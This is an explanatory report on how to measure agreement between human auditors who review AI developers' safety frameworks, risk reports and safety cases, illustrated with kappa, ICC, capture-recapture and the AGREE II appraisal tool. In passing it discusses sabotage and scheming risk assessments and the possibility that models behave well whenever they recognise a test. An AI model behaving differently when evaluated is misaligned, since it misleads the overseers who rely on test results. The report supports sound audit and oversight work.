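# Inter-rater reliability in human audits of AI developers' safety claims

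## What AI developers claim about safety, and who checks it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the severe harms those models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or committing sabotage. The documents also explain, mostly in prose, why the company thinks it has the danger under control. Developers have begun asking outside experts to review the documents and judge whether the reasoning holds. A board or regulator that plans to act on an expert's answer has good reason to ask whether another competent expert, given the same documents, would have reached the same one. Statisticians call anyone who scores or judges something a rater. Inter-rater reliability is how well a set of ratings distinguishes the things being rated, despite differences between raters.

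### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. It applies to the whole company and to models that do not exist yet. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pairs capability thresholds with the protections they call for. A model crosses one threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". For such models, Anthropic recommends that any developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic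 harm. Anthropic says it expects to meet this standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Early versions of the policy were closer to a rulebook, with defined capability levels and a promise to pause if the matching protections were not ready. Anthropic writes that it now asks for arguments because it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It concedes that, under this approach, one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

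A risk report is a document in which a developer argues how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* presents its case about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend) in eight numbered claims. These include that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

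In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from evidence to the conclusion that one of its systems can be used safely for a stated purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to older industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on treating a design as safe once it complied with the rules. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader is to treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. A safety case covers one system rather than a whole company, as a framework does, and it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe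 enough.

Few real safety cases for AI exist so far. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, lists an outside review of one from Google DeepMind, which concerns a model's inability to scheme, or work covertly against its developers. In October 2025, Anthropic published a similarly structured report under another name. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The full report (Anthropic, 2025) bases that conclusion on Claude Opus 4's capabilities and behavioural traits, and on the formal and informal safeguards around it.

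### Why the claims need a reader

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same although the risk had risen. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" in the summary of a document accompanying two newer models, to match a later section of the document. In August it raised its misalignment rating to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the change reflected its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The new rating may therefore mean that harm has become more probable, or that the company is less sure of an estimate that has hardly changed. Raters judging whether "low" is correct must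 first decide how much uncertainty the label allows for.

Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports its August claim that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" with four sub-claims. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" based on the current models' particular training, and "unlikely" based on a direct assessment of their behaviour. Whether these four justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at odds of 1 to 4 that a model has such a flaw, and that each of two lines of evidence alone would cut the odds fivefold. If the lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100. If a single fault would defeat both, such as a model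 behaving well whenever it recognises a test, the second line adds nothing and the odds stop at 1 to 20. Two careful readers could therefore accept the whole argument and still differ by a factor of five, because they disagree about whether the evidence is independent. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The sub-claim about earlier models is an argument by analogy. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) similarly opened its case about sabotage with experience of prior models. Such an argument is only as strong as the similarity between the old models and the new. In August, Anthropic also raised the objection that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Specialists disagree about how much weight this objection deserves, and measuring the old models will not settle the question.

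People still have to interpret test results, even though these look like firmer evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, which assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over the work of AI researchers. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests of autonomous work, so a high score could no longer be used to distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. How persuasive that is depends on how much a reader trusts staff to judge the model's abilities.

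Even a threshold with numbers in it can leave room for judgement. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 treats AI research as automated if models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate. Doubling is precisely defined. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. But the baseline is the pace expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe once AI is helping. The threshold also requires that it be "plausible" that automation caused a substantial part of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

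Sometimes a rater has to work out what the claim is before judging it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's walkthrough of the August argument, paraphrases the claim about known misalignment as "something like" the company having seen misbehaviour that is concerning but not catastrophic. Another reader might emphasise something else and so rate a slightly different claim.

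### What outside checkers do

In 2024, the usual complaint was that hardly anyone outside AI companies checked their safety claims. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as saying that, in standard practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside checking has since grown. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

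People use "audit" and "third-party assessment" for several different jobs. Buck mainly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and suspects that the two require such different skills that one organisation need not do both. For studying agreement between raters, it helps to divide the work further, into four tasks.

An assessor may produce new evidence by testing for dangerous capabilities or trying to break a model's safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. Testers use judgement mostly in choosing what to try and interpreting failed attempts. If a tester gets past a safeguard, others can see the result and repeat it, but a failed attempt may mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the tester was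 unimaginative.

Checking facts leaves the least room for opinion. The assessor re-runs a developer's test with the same prompts and scoring, or confirms that the company did what it says it did. The Forum reports that replication often exposes errors in the original test, or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. Results vary between runs because the models are not deterministic, but assessors can measure that variation by repeating the test.

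A third job is to check whether a developer kept its commitments. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of this kind about once a year, which covers procedure and expressly excludes outcomes. Some commitments can be checked by counting, such as the interval between risk reports or the promise to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Others require judgment, such as Anthropic's statement that it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes in its safeguards do not significantly increase the risk. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the attempt was strong and whether the increase was significant.

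The fourth is to judge whether the argument holds, which depends almost entirely on the reviewer's judgement. The Forum calls it holistic review. The reviewer traces the chain from evidence to conclusion and looks for weak inferences, unstated assumptions, or absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence. The review of test methods is similar. There the assessor asks, for instance, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The Forum acknowledges that holistic review varies with the reviewer's expertise and analytical framework. Some reviewers have only the argument to assess. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the document.

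### Scores, verdicts and lists of flaws

Whatever the task, an audit can produce a score, a verdict or a list of flaws, and raters can disagree about each in a different way.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) scores frameworks on a six-grade scale, from A for "gold standard" to F for "substandard". The grade depends on how far a framework satisfies the criteria, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort behind it is in proportion to the stakes. The paper suggests applying the rubric through a survey of outside researchers, an audit, or a Delphi study, in which participants grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades. Because the grades are ordered, raters who give a B and a C disagree less than raters who give a B and an F. Organisations that publish scorecards of AI developers also use scores of this kind.

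Safety cases exist to inform verdicts, which are decisions to accept or reject, such as whether to release a model. Two raters' verdicts either match or do not. A pass mark turns any score into a verdict, so two raters whose scores differ only slightly disagree completely if the mark falls between them.

When asked for reasons, a reviewer gives a list of flaws. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to assess the report's reasoning, to state which key claims they dispute and why, and to recommend ways of reducing the risk. Two reviewers' lists can have no item in common without contradicting each other, because each reviewer may have missed what the other found. Two reviewers can also list the same flaw but disagree about whether it is fatal, and so reach different verdicts from the same list.

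### What disagreement costs

If an audit's result depends heavily on who carries it out, a developer that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient one without doing anything improper, by returning to the reviewers whose outlook is closest to its own. Anthropic selects its external reviewers itself, after consulting its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of its policy. It bars reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers may have neither a financial interest in it nor close personal ties to its staff. These are sensible rules against conflicts of interest, but they do not address honest differences in severity, a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others.

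According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), the assurance an assessment gives depends on its independence, including whether the developer controls the questions and the disclosure of the findings. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A regulator who receives a damning review cannot tell whether the safety case is bad or the reviewer is harsh without knowing how other reviewers would have judged the same document. Often there is only one review. Anthropic's policy requires external review only in certain circumstances, and one reviewer is enough. It also lets the company divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so each section may have only one outside reader. The problem is worse when the evidence is private. Buck describes assessors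 who see confidential material and publish only their conclusions, without being able to disclose the facts behind them. The public cannot retrace their reasoning, so the natural check would be a second assessor with the same access.

Reviewers can agree on a verdict that is wrong. Reliability concerns whether ratings depend on the document or on the person rating it, while validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure, here the safety of a system. Ten reviewers' ratings could be reliable but not valid if they all gave a safety case the same high mark because it was clearly written and thoroughly referenced, or because they relied on the same misleading test result. But if two reviewers give opposite verdicts on whether a system is safe enough, one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement sets a minimum on how often a method errs. If 40 of every 100 pairs of reviewers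 disagree in this way, at least 40 of the 200 verdicts, or one in five, are wrong.

People who rely on an audit care about its validity, which is very hard to test for AI safety cases. The catastrophes they address are rare or have never happened, so nobody can check a verdict of "safe enough" against the outcome. Even in industries that have used safety cases for decades, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they work, and critics there have long argued that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to review well. Agreement between raters, however, can already be measured by having several people rate the same document independently.

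## How agreement between raters is measured

To measure agreement, a researcher has several raters assess the same documents independently. The choice of statistic depends on whether the raters give verdicts, grades, numerical scores or lists of flaws. Most of the statistics compare the disagreement between raters with a baseline, such as how often they would disagree by chance or how much the documents themselves differ. The same ratings can look reliable or very unreliable depending on the baseline, so a reliability figure means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher chose.

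### Verdicts

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. If two auditors each judge whether 100 claims in a safety case hold up and give the same verdict on 85, their percent agreement is 85%. The figure is easy to understand, but raters can reach a high one without judging the cases. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, consider two raters who each independently say yes to 90% of cases. They both say yes to 81% and both say no to 1%, so they agree on 82%.

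In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that takes out this sort of agreement, and researchers now call it Cohen's kappa. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is percent agreement written as a fraction. Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' acceptance rates plus the product of their rejection rates. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

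The table shows two invented audits of 100 claims each. In both, the auditors agree on 85 claims, and their 15 disagreements split 8 to 7.

| | Most claims pass | About half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both auditors accept | 80 | 43 |
| Both auditors reject | 5 | 42 |
| Only the first accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 78% | 50% |
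| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Agreement on rejections | 40% | 85% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the audit where most claims pass, the first auditor accepts 88 of 100 claims and the second accepts 87. Chance agreement is therefore 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78. The auditors agree on 85% of claims, which is 0.07 above chance out of a possible 0.22, so kappa is 0.31. In the other audit, chance agreement is only 0.50, so the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

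Agreement on rejections can be measured without estimating how often auditors would agree by chance. It is twice the number of claims that both auditors reject, divided by the total number of rejections the two make. For example, if most claims pass and the auditors make 25 rejections in total, with both rejecting the same 5 claims, their agreement on rejections is 10 out of 25, or 40%. A developer who hears from one auditor that a claim fails would hear the same from the other less than half the time.

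Kappa can be lower for one set of claims than for another even when the auditors are equally skilled at judging both. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) shows this with a model in which each rater has a fixed accuracy, the same for good cases as for bad ones, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, the raters' rate of agreement stays constant whatever the mix of cases, while kappa is highest for an even mix and approaches zero as one kind of case disappears. Suppose each auditor judges 92% of claims correctly. If 50 of the 100 claims are unsound, the model predicts almost exactly the right-hand column of the table. If only 5 are unsound, it predicts almost exactly the left-hand column.

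Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree on 94% of 125 cases, yet a close relative of kappa is −0.03. Gwet attributes the paradox to how older coefficients estimate chance agreement and proposes AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet assumes that raters guess only when they do not know the answer, and that each guess is a fair coin toss, so it produces a match half the time. Because guesses cannot be observed, Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts split, reasoning that raters who guess a lot will produce a near-even split even where one answer is rare. If q is the two raters' average acceptance rate, estimated chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.5. With most claims passing and q at 0.875, chance agreement drops to 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81.

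AC1 rises as verdicts become more lopsided, whereas kappa falls. Vach and Gerke think this is backwards. They point out that 2q(1 − q) is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree, which makes it an odd thing to subtract from agreement. In their example, two raters who each say yes to 90% of cases at random have a kappa of 0 by definition but an AC1 of 0.78. In a more extreme example, both raters accept 90% of cases but never reject the same one, so kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is 0.76.

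The published comparisons mostly favour AC1, but their data can also be read as favouring kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three raters classify 57 randomised medical trials. Agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 84%, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec and colleagues treat the kappa as an artefact and recommend AC1 in general. But one rater never chose "community", while the others chose it four and six times, so the three never agreed that a trial belonged in this rarer category. Agreement on a trial's design was 72%, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Here Zec and colleagues suggest that the raters lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, which is a real failure of the rating process that the low kappa reflected.

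*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, preferred AC1 because it stayed close to percent agreement across psychiatric diagnoses. For one disorder, a pair of clinicians assessed eight patients, and only one clinician diagnosed the disorder, in a single patient. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86, but eight patients are too few to support either number.

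For audits of safety claims, the practical solution is to publish the counts. A developer presumably believes most of what it writes in a safety case, so most claims will probably pass, and the audit is valuable for the few that do not. From an AC1 of 0.81, a reader could not tell that the auditors agree on only 40% of rejections. A kappa of 0.31 would suggest the problem, but kappa would also change if the developer added obviously true claims to its case. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* describes a plan to rate journals' openness policies and report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, along with a kappa for several raters.

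### Grades and missing ratings

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. This suits verdicts but not ordered grades, such as those in the rubric for AI safety frameworks. Weighted kappa attaches a penalty to each disagreement according to its distance on the scale:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa can penalize each disagreement by the number of grades between the two ratings (linear weights) or by the square of that number (quadratic weights). If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, weighted kappa equals plain kappa.

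Suppose two raters grade ten frameworks, and each awards two Bs, three Cs, three Ds and two Es. They give the same grade to four frameworks and differ by one grade on the other six. Plain kappa is 0.19, which looks low, but linear weights raise it to 0.47 and quadratic weights to 0.71. The quadratic figure is more informative for someone who wants to know whether raters can tell a good framework from a bad one. If a decision depends on whether a framework gets at least a C, the reader should check how often the raters disagree about that.

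Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for researchers who sort texts into categories, has the same structure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

With alpha, as with weighted kappa, the researcher chooses the penalty for each kind of disagreement. Kappa's expected disagreement is based on how often each rater gives each verdict, while alpha's is the average penalty between two ratings drawn at random from the pooled ratings of all raters. In the two audits of 100 claims, alpha is 0.32 and 0.70, so it is as sensitive as kappa to lopsided verdicts.

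Alpha's practical advantage is that it accommodates any number of raters and, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, still works when some ratings are missing, because the calculation uses whichever pairs of ratings exist. Missing ratings would be normal in an audit of a long risk report whose sections go to different specialists. Sections rated by only one person are left out of the calculation.

### Scores

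A correlation coefficient is the wrong measure of agreement between numerical scores because it ignores consistent differences between raters. If one auditor gives every document three marks fewer than another, their scores correlate perfectly, but they will disagree about whether documents near the pass mark should pass. Using correlation this way is a common mistake. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of the 29 studies with continuous scores used a correlation and did not calculate the more suitable statistic, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

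The ICC is based on a model of why scores differ. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as the average over all documents plus amounts for the document's quality, the rater's severity, the interaction between rater and document, and random noise. Interaction is a rater's particular reaction to a particular document. For example, a virologist might mark down a thin biosecurity section that a software engineer lets pass, even though the two are equally strict overall. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same document again with no memory of the first time.

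Statisticians measure each source by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent sources simply add up. Imagine that auditors mark safety cases out of 20, and that the variance in their marks is 4 for document quality, 2 for rater severity, 3 for interaction and 1 for noise. The total is 10. The ICC is the part that comes from real differences between documents:

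ICC = document / (document + severity + interaction + noise) = 4 / 10 = 0.40

Researchers usually have to lump interaction and noise together. If each rater scores each document only once, an unusual score could reflect either the rater's settled opinion of that document or carelessness. To separate the two, the raters would have to score the same documents again.

The same marks can yield several different ICCs. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms, and two of the choices among them matter most for audits. One is whether to treat differences in severity as error. For absolute agreement, severity stays in the formula, as above. For consistency, the researcher leaves it out, on the grounds that a uniformly strict rater still puts documents in the right order. The other choice is between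 the reliability of one rater and that of a panel's average. Averaging over a panel divides every rater-related variance by the number of raters. With the invented variances, the choices give these results:

| | Absolute agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean of three raters | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mean of six raters | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A researcher could thus describe one set of marks as having a reliability of 0.40 or of 0.86, and both figures would be correct. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers who want to defend a rating procedure can choose the coefficient that makes it look most reliable. Readers often cannot tell when this has happened. None of the palliative care studies that used an ICC stated which version.

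Whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the marks will be used. A magazine that ranks developers by the scores of one fixed panel needs only consistency. A regulator with a pass mark needs absolute agreement, because whether a developer passes may depend on how strict its auditor is. By the same logic, Koo and Li recommend using the single-rater figure if one auditor will do the actual audit, even if the reliability study used six. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both consistency and absolute agreement, because a gap between them shows that some raters are stricter than others. Here consistency is 0.50 and absolute agreement is 0.40, and closing the gap would take training or a statistical adjustment for each rater's strictness.

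Some textbooks also offer a choice between treating the raters in a study as a sample from a larger group and treating them as the only raters of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that the second option is rarely, if ever, appropriate. Their position fits audits well, because a client reading a reliability study usually wants to know about the auditor it will hire next, who may not have been in the study.

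The ICC also depends on how much the documents in the study differ in quality. In the invented example, the raters' combined variance for severity, interaction and noise is 6 and the document variance is 4, which gives a single-rater ICC of 0.40. If the same raters scored safety cases that differed more in quality, with a document variance of 16, the ICC would rise to 16/22, or 0.73. If the safety cases were nearly equal in quality, with a document variance of 1, it would fall to 1/7, or 0.14. In all three studies, an auditor's mark typically differs from the document's true score (the average over all possible auditors) by about 2.4 marks out of 20. This typical error is called the standard error of measurement, and it equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of (1 − reliability).

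The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) tends to be low when the rated documents are similar. This matters for AI because few developers write safety cases, and those that do may write similar ones. A low ICC from a study of three leading companies would not prove that the auditors were careless, and adding a plainly bad document to the sample could raise it. Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied cases and three raters where possible, but it would be hard to find 30 published AI safety cases of any sort. Until there are more, the standard error of measurement is probably more useful, because a regulator can compare it directly with a document's distance from the pass mark.

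The way raters are assigned also affects which reliability statistics can be calculated. If every document has its own set of reviewers, as happens when each company hires its own, no calculation can separate a reviewer's general severity from their reaction to that document. Researchers then can't calculate the consistency ICC and must use a cruder version that combines all differences between reviewers into a single error term. If every document has only one reviewer, they can't calculate inter-rater reliability.

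### What a larger panel can and cannot fix

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability r of one:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.40, a panel of 3 reaches 0.67, 6 reach 0.80, 14 reach 0.90 and 29 reach 0.95. Because each further gain takes more raters, whether an audit can afford a panel depends largely on the reliability it needs, which in turn depends on how serious a wrong verdict would be.

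Real ratings can follow the Spearman-Brown formula closely. In Ivković, Park and colleagues (2026), *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four appraisers scored 11 clinical guidelines for a rare blood vessel disease on a 23-item appraisal instrument. The average ICC was 0.73 for one appraiser and 0.91 for the mean of four, where the formula predicts 0.92. However, Ivković and colleagues calculated a separate ICC for each guideline across its 23 items, so the figures describe how well the appraisers distinguished a guideline's strong points from its weak ones. The appraisers could do this reliably and still disagree about which guideline was best. Anyone applying such figures to AI audits should first check what the raters were distinguishing.

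Adding criteria to the appraisal instrument is a tempting alternative to adding raters, since criteria cost less. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter supplies the arithmetic for weighing one against the other. When several raters score every document on several criteria, the error in a document's average has three parts:

- the variance from documents doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular criteria, divided by the number of criteria
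- the variance from raters' opinions of particular documents, divided by the number of raters
- the remaining variance, divided by the number of criteria times the number of raters

In an invented example, the variance is 4 for document quality, 6 for error from the choice of criteria, 2 for error from the choice of rater, and 12 for residual error. One rater using ten criteria achieves a reliability of 0.51. Tripling the criteria raises it to 0.61, while tripling the raters instead raises it to 0.71 with the same number of ratings. With one rater, reliability can't exceed 0.67 however many criteria are added, because a rater who dislikes a document overall will score it lower on every criterion. If raters differ little and criteria vary a lot, adding criteria helps more than adding raters, so a small trial is useful before designing the audit.

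None of this works if raters share errors, because Spearman-Brown assumes that their errors are independent. If, in the example with marks out of 20, half of the document variance of 4 comes from polished prose that every auditor rewards alike, the ICC calculation still counts the whole 4 as real difference between documents. With fourteen auditors, the calculated reliability would be 0.90, but only 45% of the variance in their average marks would reflect the quality of the safety cases. Adding more auditors could not raise that share above 50%.

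An error that applies equally to all documents is even harder to detect. If every available auditor scores every document two marks too high because they all trained in the same place, the differences between documents and every ICC stay the same, but several documents that should fail will pass.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar problem in AI models that act as judges. These models tend to favour the first of two answers, so two of them can agree because they share the bias. Researchers expose it by swapping the order of the answers, since a biased judge then changes its choice. Organisers could run an equivalent check on human auditors by giving some of them the same argument in plainer prose, or by planting a known flaw.

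Raters' scores also become dependent if the raters talk before scoring. If the group follows its most confident member, five scores may reflect little more than one person's judgement. Treating them as scores from five independent raters in the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate the panel's reliability. Discussion may still improve the final verdict, but to measure reliability the organisers have to collect the scores before it begins.

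### Lists of flaws

When reviewers return lists of flaws, kappa is not available, because it requires a count of the cases that both raters passed. Nobody can count the flaws that neither reviewer noticed, or the places where there was no flaw to notice. The simplest substitute is overlap:

overlap = flaws that both reviewers found / flaws that at least one of them found

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a safety case and another finds 10, with 4 in common. Together they find 18 different flaws, so the overlap is 4/18, or 22%.

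Two competent reviewers can easily produce lists of flaws that overlap very little, where overlap is the share of all the flaws found that appear on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and each has a probability p of noticing any given flaw, the expected overlap is p/(2 − p). Reviewers who each catch a third of the flaws will overlap by about 20%, and those who each catch half will overlap by about 33%. Overlap reaches 67% only when each catches 80%. Differences in list length also limit overlap. Lists of 12 and 10 flaws can overlap by at most 83%, even if every flaw on the shorter list is also on the longer one. A low overlap therefore shows mainly that each reviewer missed a lot. To learn whether two reviewers disagree, a researcher would have to show each of them the other's list and ask which items they accept.

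Low overlap also contains information about the flaws that nobody found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works on lists of flaws:

estimated total = (first reviewer's flaws × second reviewer's flaws) / shared flaws

In the example, the second reviewer found 4 of the 12 flaws the first reviewer found, or a third. If the second reviewer found a third of all the flaws, then the 10 flaws on the second reviewer's list are a third of an estimated total of 30. The two reviewers found 18 between them, so an estimated 12 remain unfound.

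The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, that everything on the lists is a real flaw, and that whoever compares the lists matches the items correctly. Reviews of safety cases are likely to violate all four assumptions to some degree, and some violations raise the estimate while others lower it.

The estimate is too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the 4 shared flaws are obvious, and among the subtler ones, one reviewer found 8 and the other found 6, with none in common. With no overlap, the method cannot put an upper limit on the number of subtle flaws, and the estimate of 30 would be misleadingly low. The same would be true if the reviewers had talked to each other or had both read the same published criticism beforehand.

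Capture-recapture overestimates the total number of flaws when reviewers specialise. If a biologist finds all 12 flaws that bear on biology and a security expert finds all 10 that bear on security, with 4 flaws belonging to both fields, the true total is 18 and they have missed nothing, but the formula gives 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4). False alarms also raise the estimate, since two reviewers rarely report the same imaginary flaw. Capture-recapture is therefore harder to interpret when developers choose reviewers for their complementary expertise, which is sensible for other reasons.

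The estimate of 30 flaws is also uncertain because the counts are small. A common correction for small counts lowers it to about 28, with a standard error of about 7 even if every assumption holds. A single matching decision can change the estimate by a similar amount. If the person comparing the lists finds 5 shared flaws instead of 4, the estimate drops to 24, and if they find 3, it rises to 40. One reviewer may write that the developer's testers gave up too early, and another that the tests probably understate what the model can do. The person matching the lists must judge whether those are one flaw or two, so a careful study would have two people match the lists separately and report how often they agreed.

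## Appraisal tools for clinical guidelines and medical studies

Medicine has the longest record of experts scoring policy-like documents with an appraisal instrument, which is a fixed list of criteria with a scoring scale. The experts score clinical practice guidelines, in which a professional society or health agency reviews the evidence on a condition and recommends treatments. Like AI risk reports, these guidelines contain prose arguments from evidence to a conclusion that other people will act on. By 2013 there were at least forty instruments for appraising guidelines, according to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, and AGREE II is the most used.

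### How AGREE II works

Brouwers, Kho and colleagues (2010), in *AGREE II*, presented the instrument as a revision of one from 2003. The name stands for Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation. It has 23 items in six domains:

- scope and purpose (3 items), such as whether the guideline describes the patients it applies to
- stakeholder involvement (3), such as whether the developers sought patients' views
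- rigour of development (8), such as whether they searched for evidence systematically
- clarity of presentation (3), such as whether a reader can easily find the key recommendations
- applicability (4), such as whether the guideline covers costs and barriers to its use
- editorial independence (2), which concerns funding and conflicts of interest

An appraiser scores each item from 1 to 7. A 1 means the information is missing or very poorly reported, and a 7 means the reporting is exceptional and meets every criterion in the user's manual. For each item, the manual lists the criteria, the usual places to look in the document, and the terms that writers tend to use. One appraisal takes about an hour and a half. Brouwers and colleagues recommend at least two appraisers per guideline, and preferably four, who need not be experts in the guideline's subject.

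The appraisers' scores in a domain add up to a total, which they then convert to a percentage of the possible range:

scaled score = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

For a three-item domain and two appraisers, totals run from 6 to 42. A total of 27 gives 21/36, or 58%, and a total of 28 gives 61%. That one point can matter because many users treat 60% as a pass, although the instrument's developers set no pass mark. Users also disagree about how many domains a guideline must pass to count as high quality. *A Systematic Critical Appraisal of Non-Pharmacological Management of Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Brosseau, Rahman et al., 2014) requires 60% in three domains, one of which must be rigour of development. *Recommendations for Diagnosis and Treatment of Lumbosacral Radicular Pain* (Khorami, Oliveira et al., 2021) requires five domains. A guideline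 that passes in rigour and three other domains is therefore "high quality" under the first rule and "average" under the second, even if every appraiser gives it identical scores.

Finally, each appraiser rates the guideline's overall quality from 1 to 7 and decides whether to recommend it, recommend it with modifications, or reject it. Neither judgment is calculated from the domain scores.

Brouwers and colleagues state that the items do not cover whether the recommendations are clinically right, so a panel can give top marks to a thoroughly documented guideline that recommends the wrong drug. An instrument of the same design for AI would have the same limit.

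### How closely appraisers agree

The development study tested reliability only in an exploratory way. Domains needed between two and five appraisers to reach a reliability of 0.7, according to NCCMT's *Critically appraising practice guidelines*, a summary by a Canadian public health centre. *An Evaluation of Web-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines for Managing Problems* reports that reliability with four appraisers ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across domains. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single appraiser's reliability would be about 0.30 in the weakest domain and 0.57 in the strongest. Two appraisers, the official minimum, would reach only about 0.46 in the weakest.

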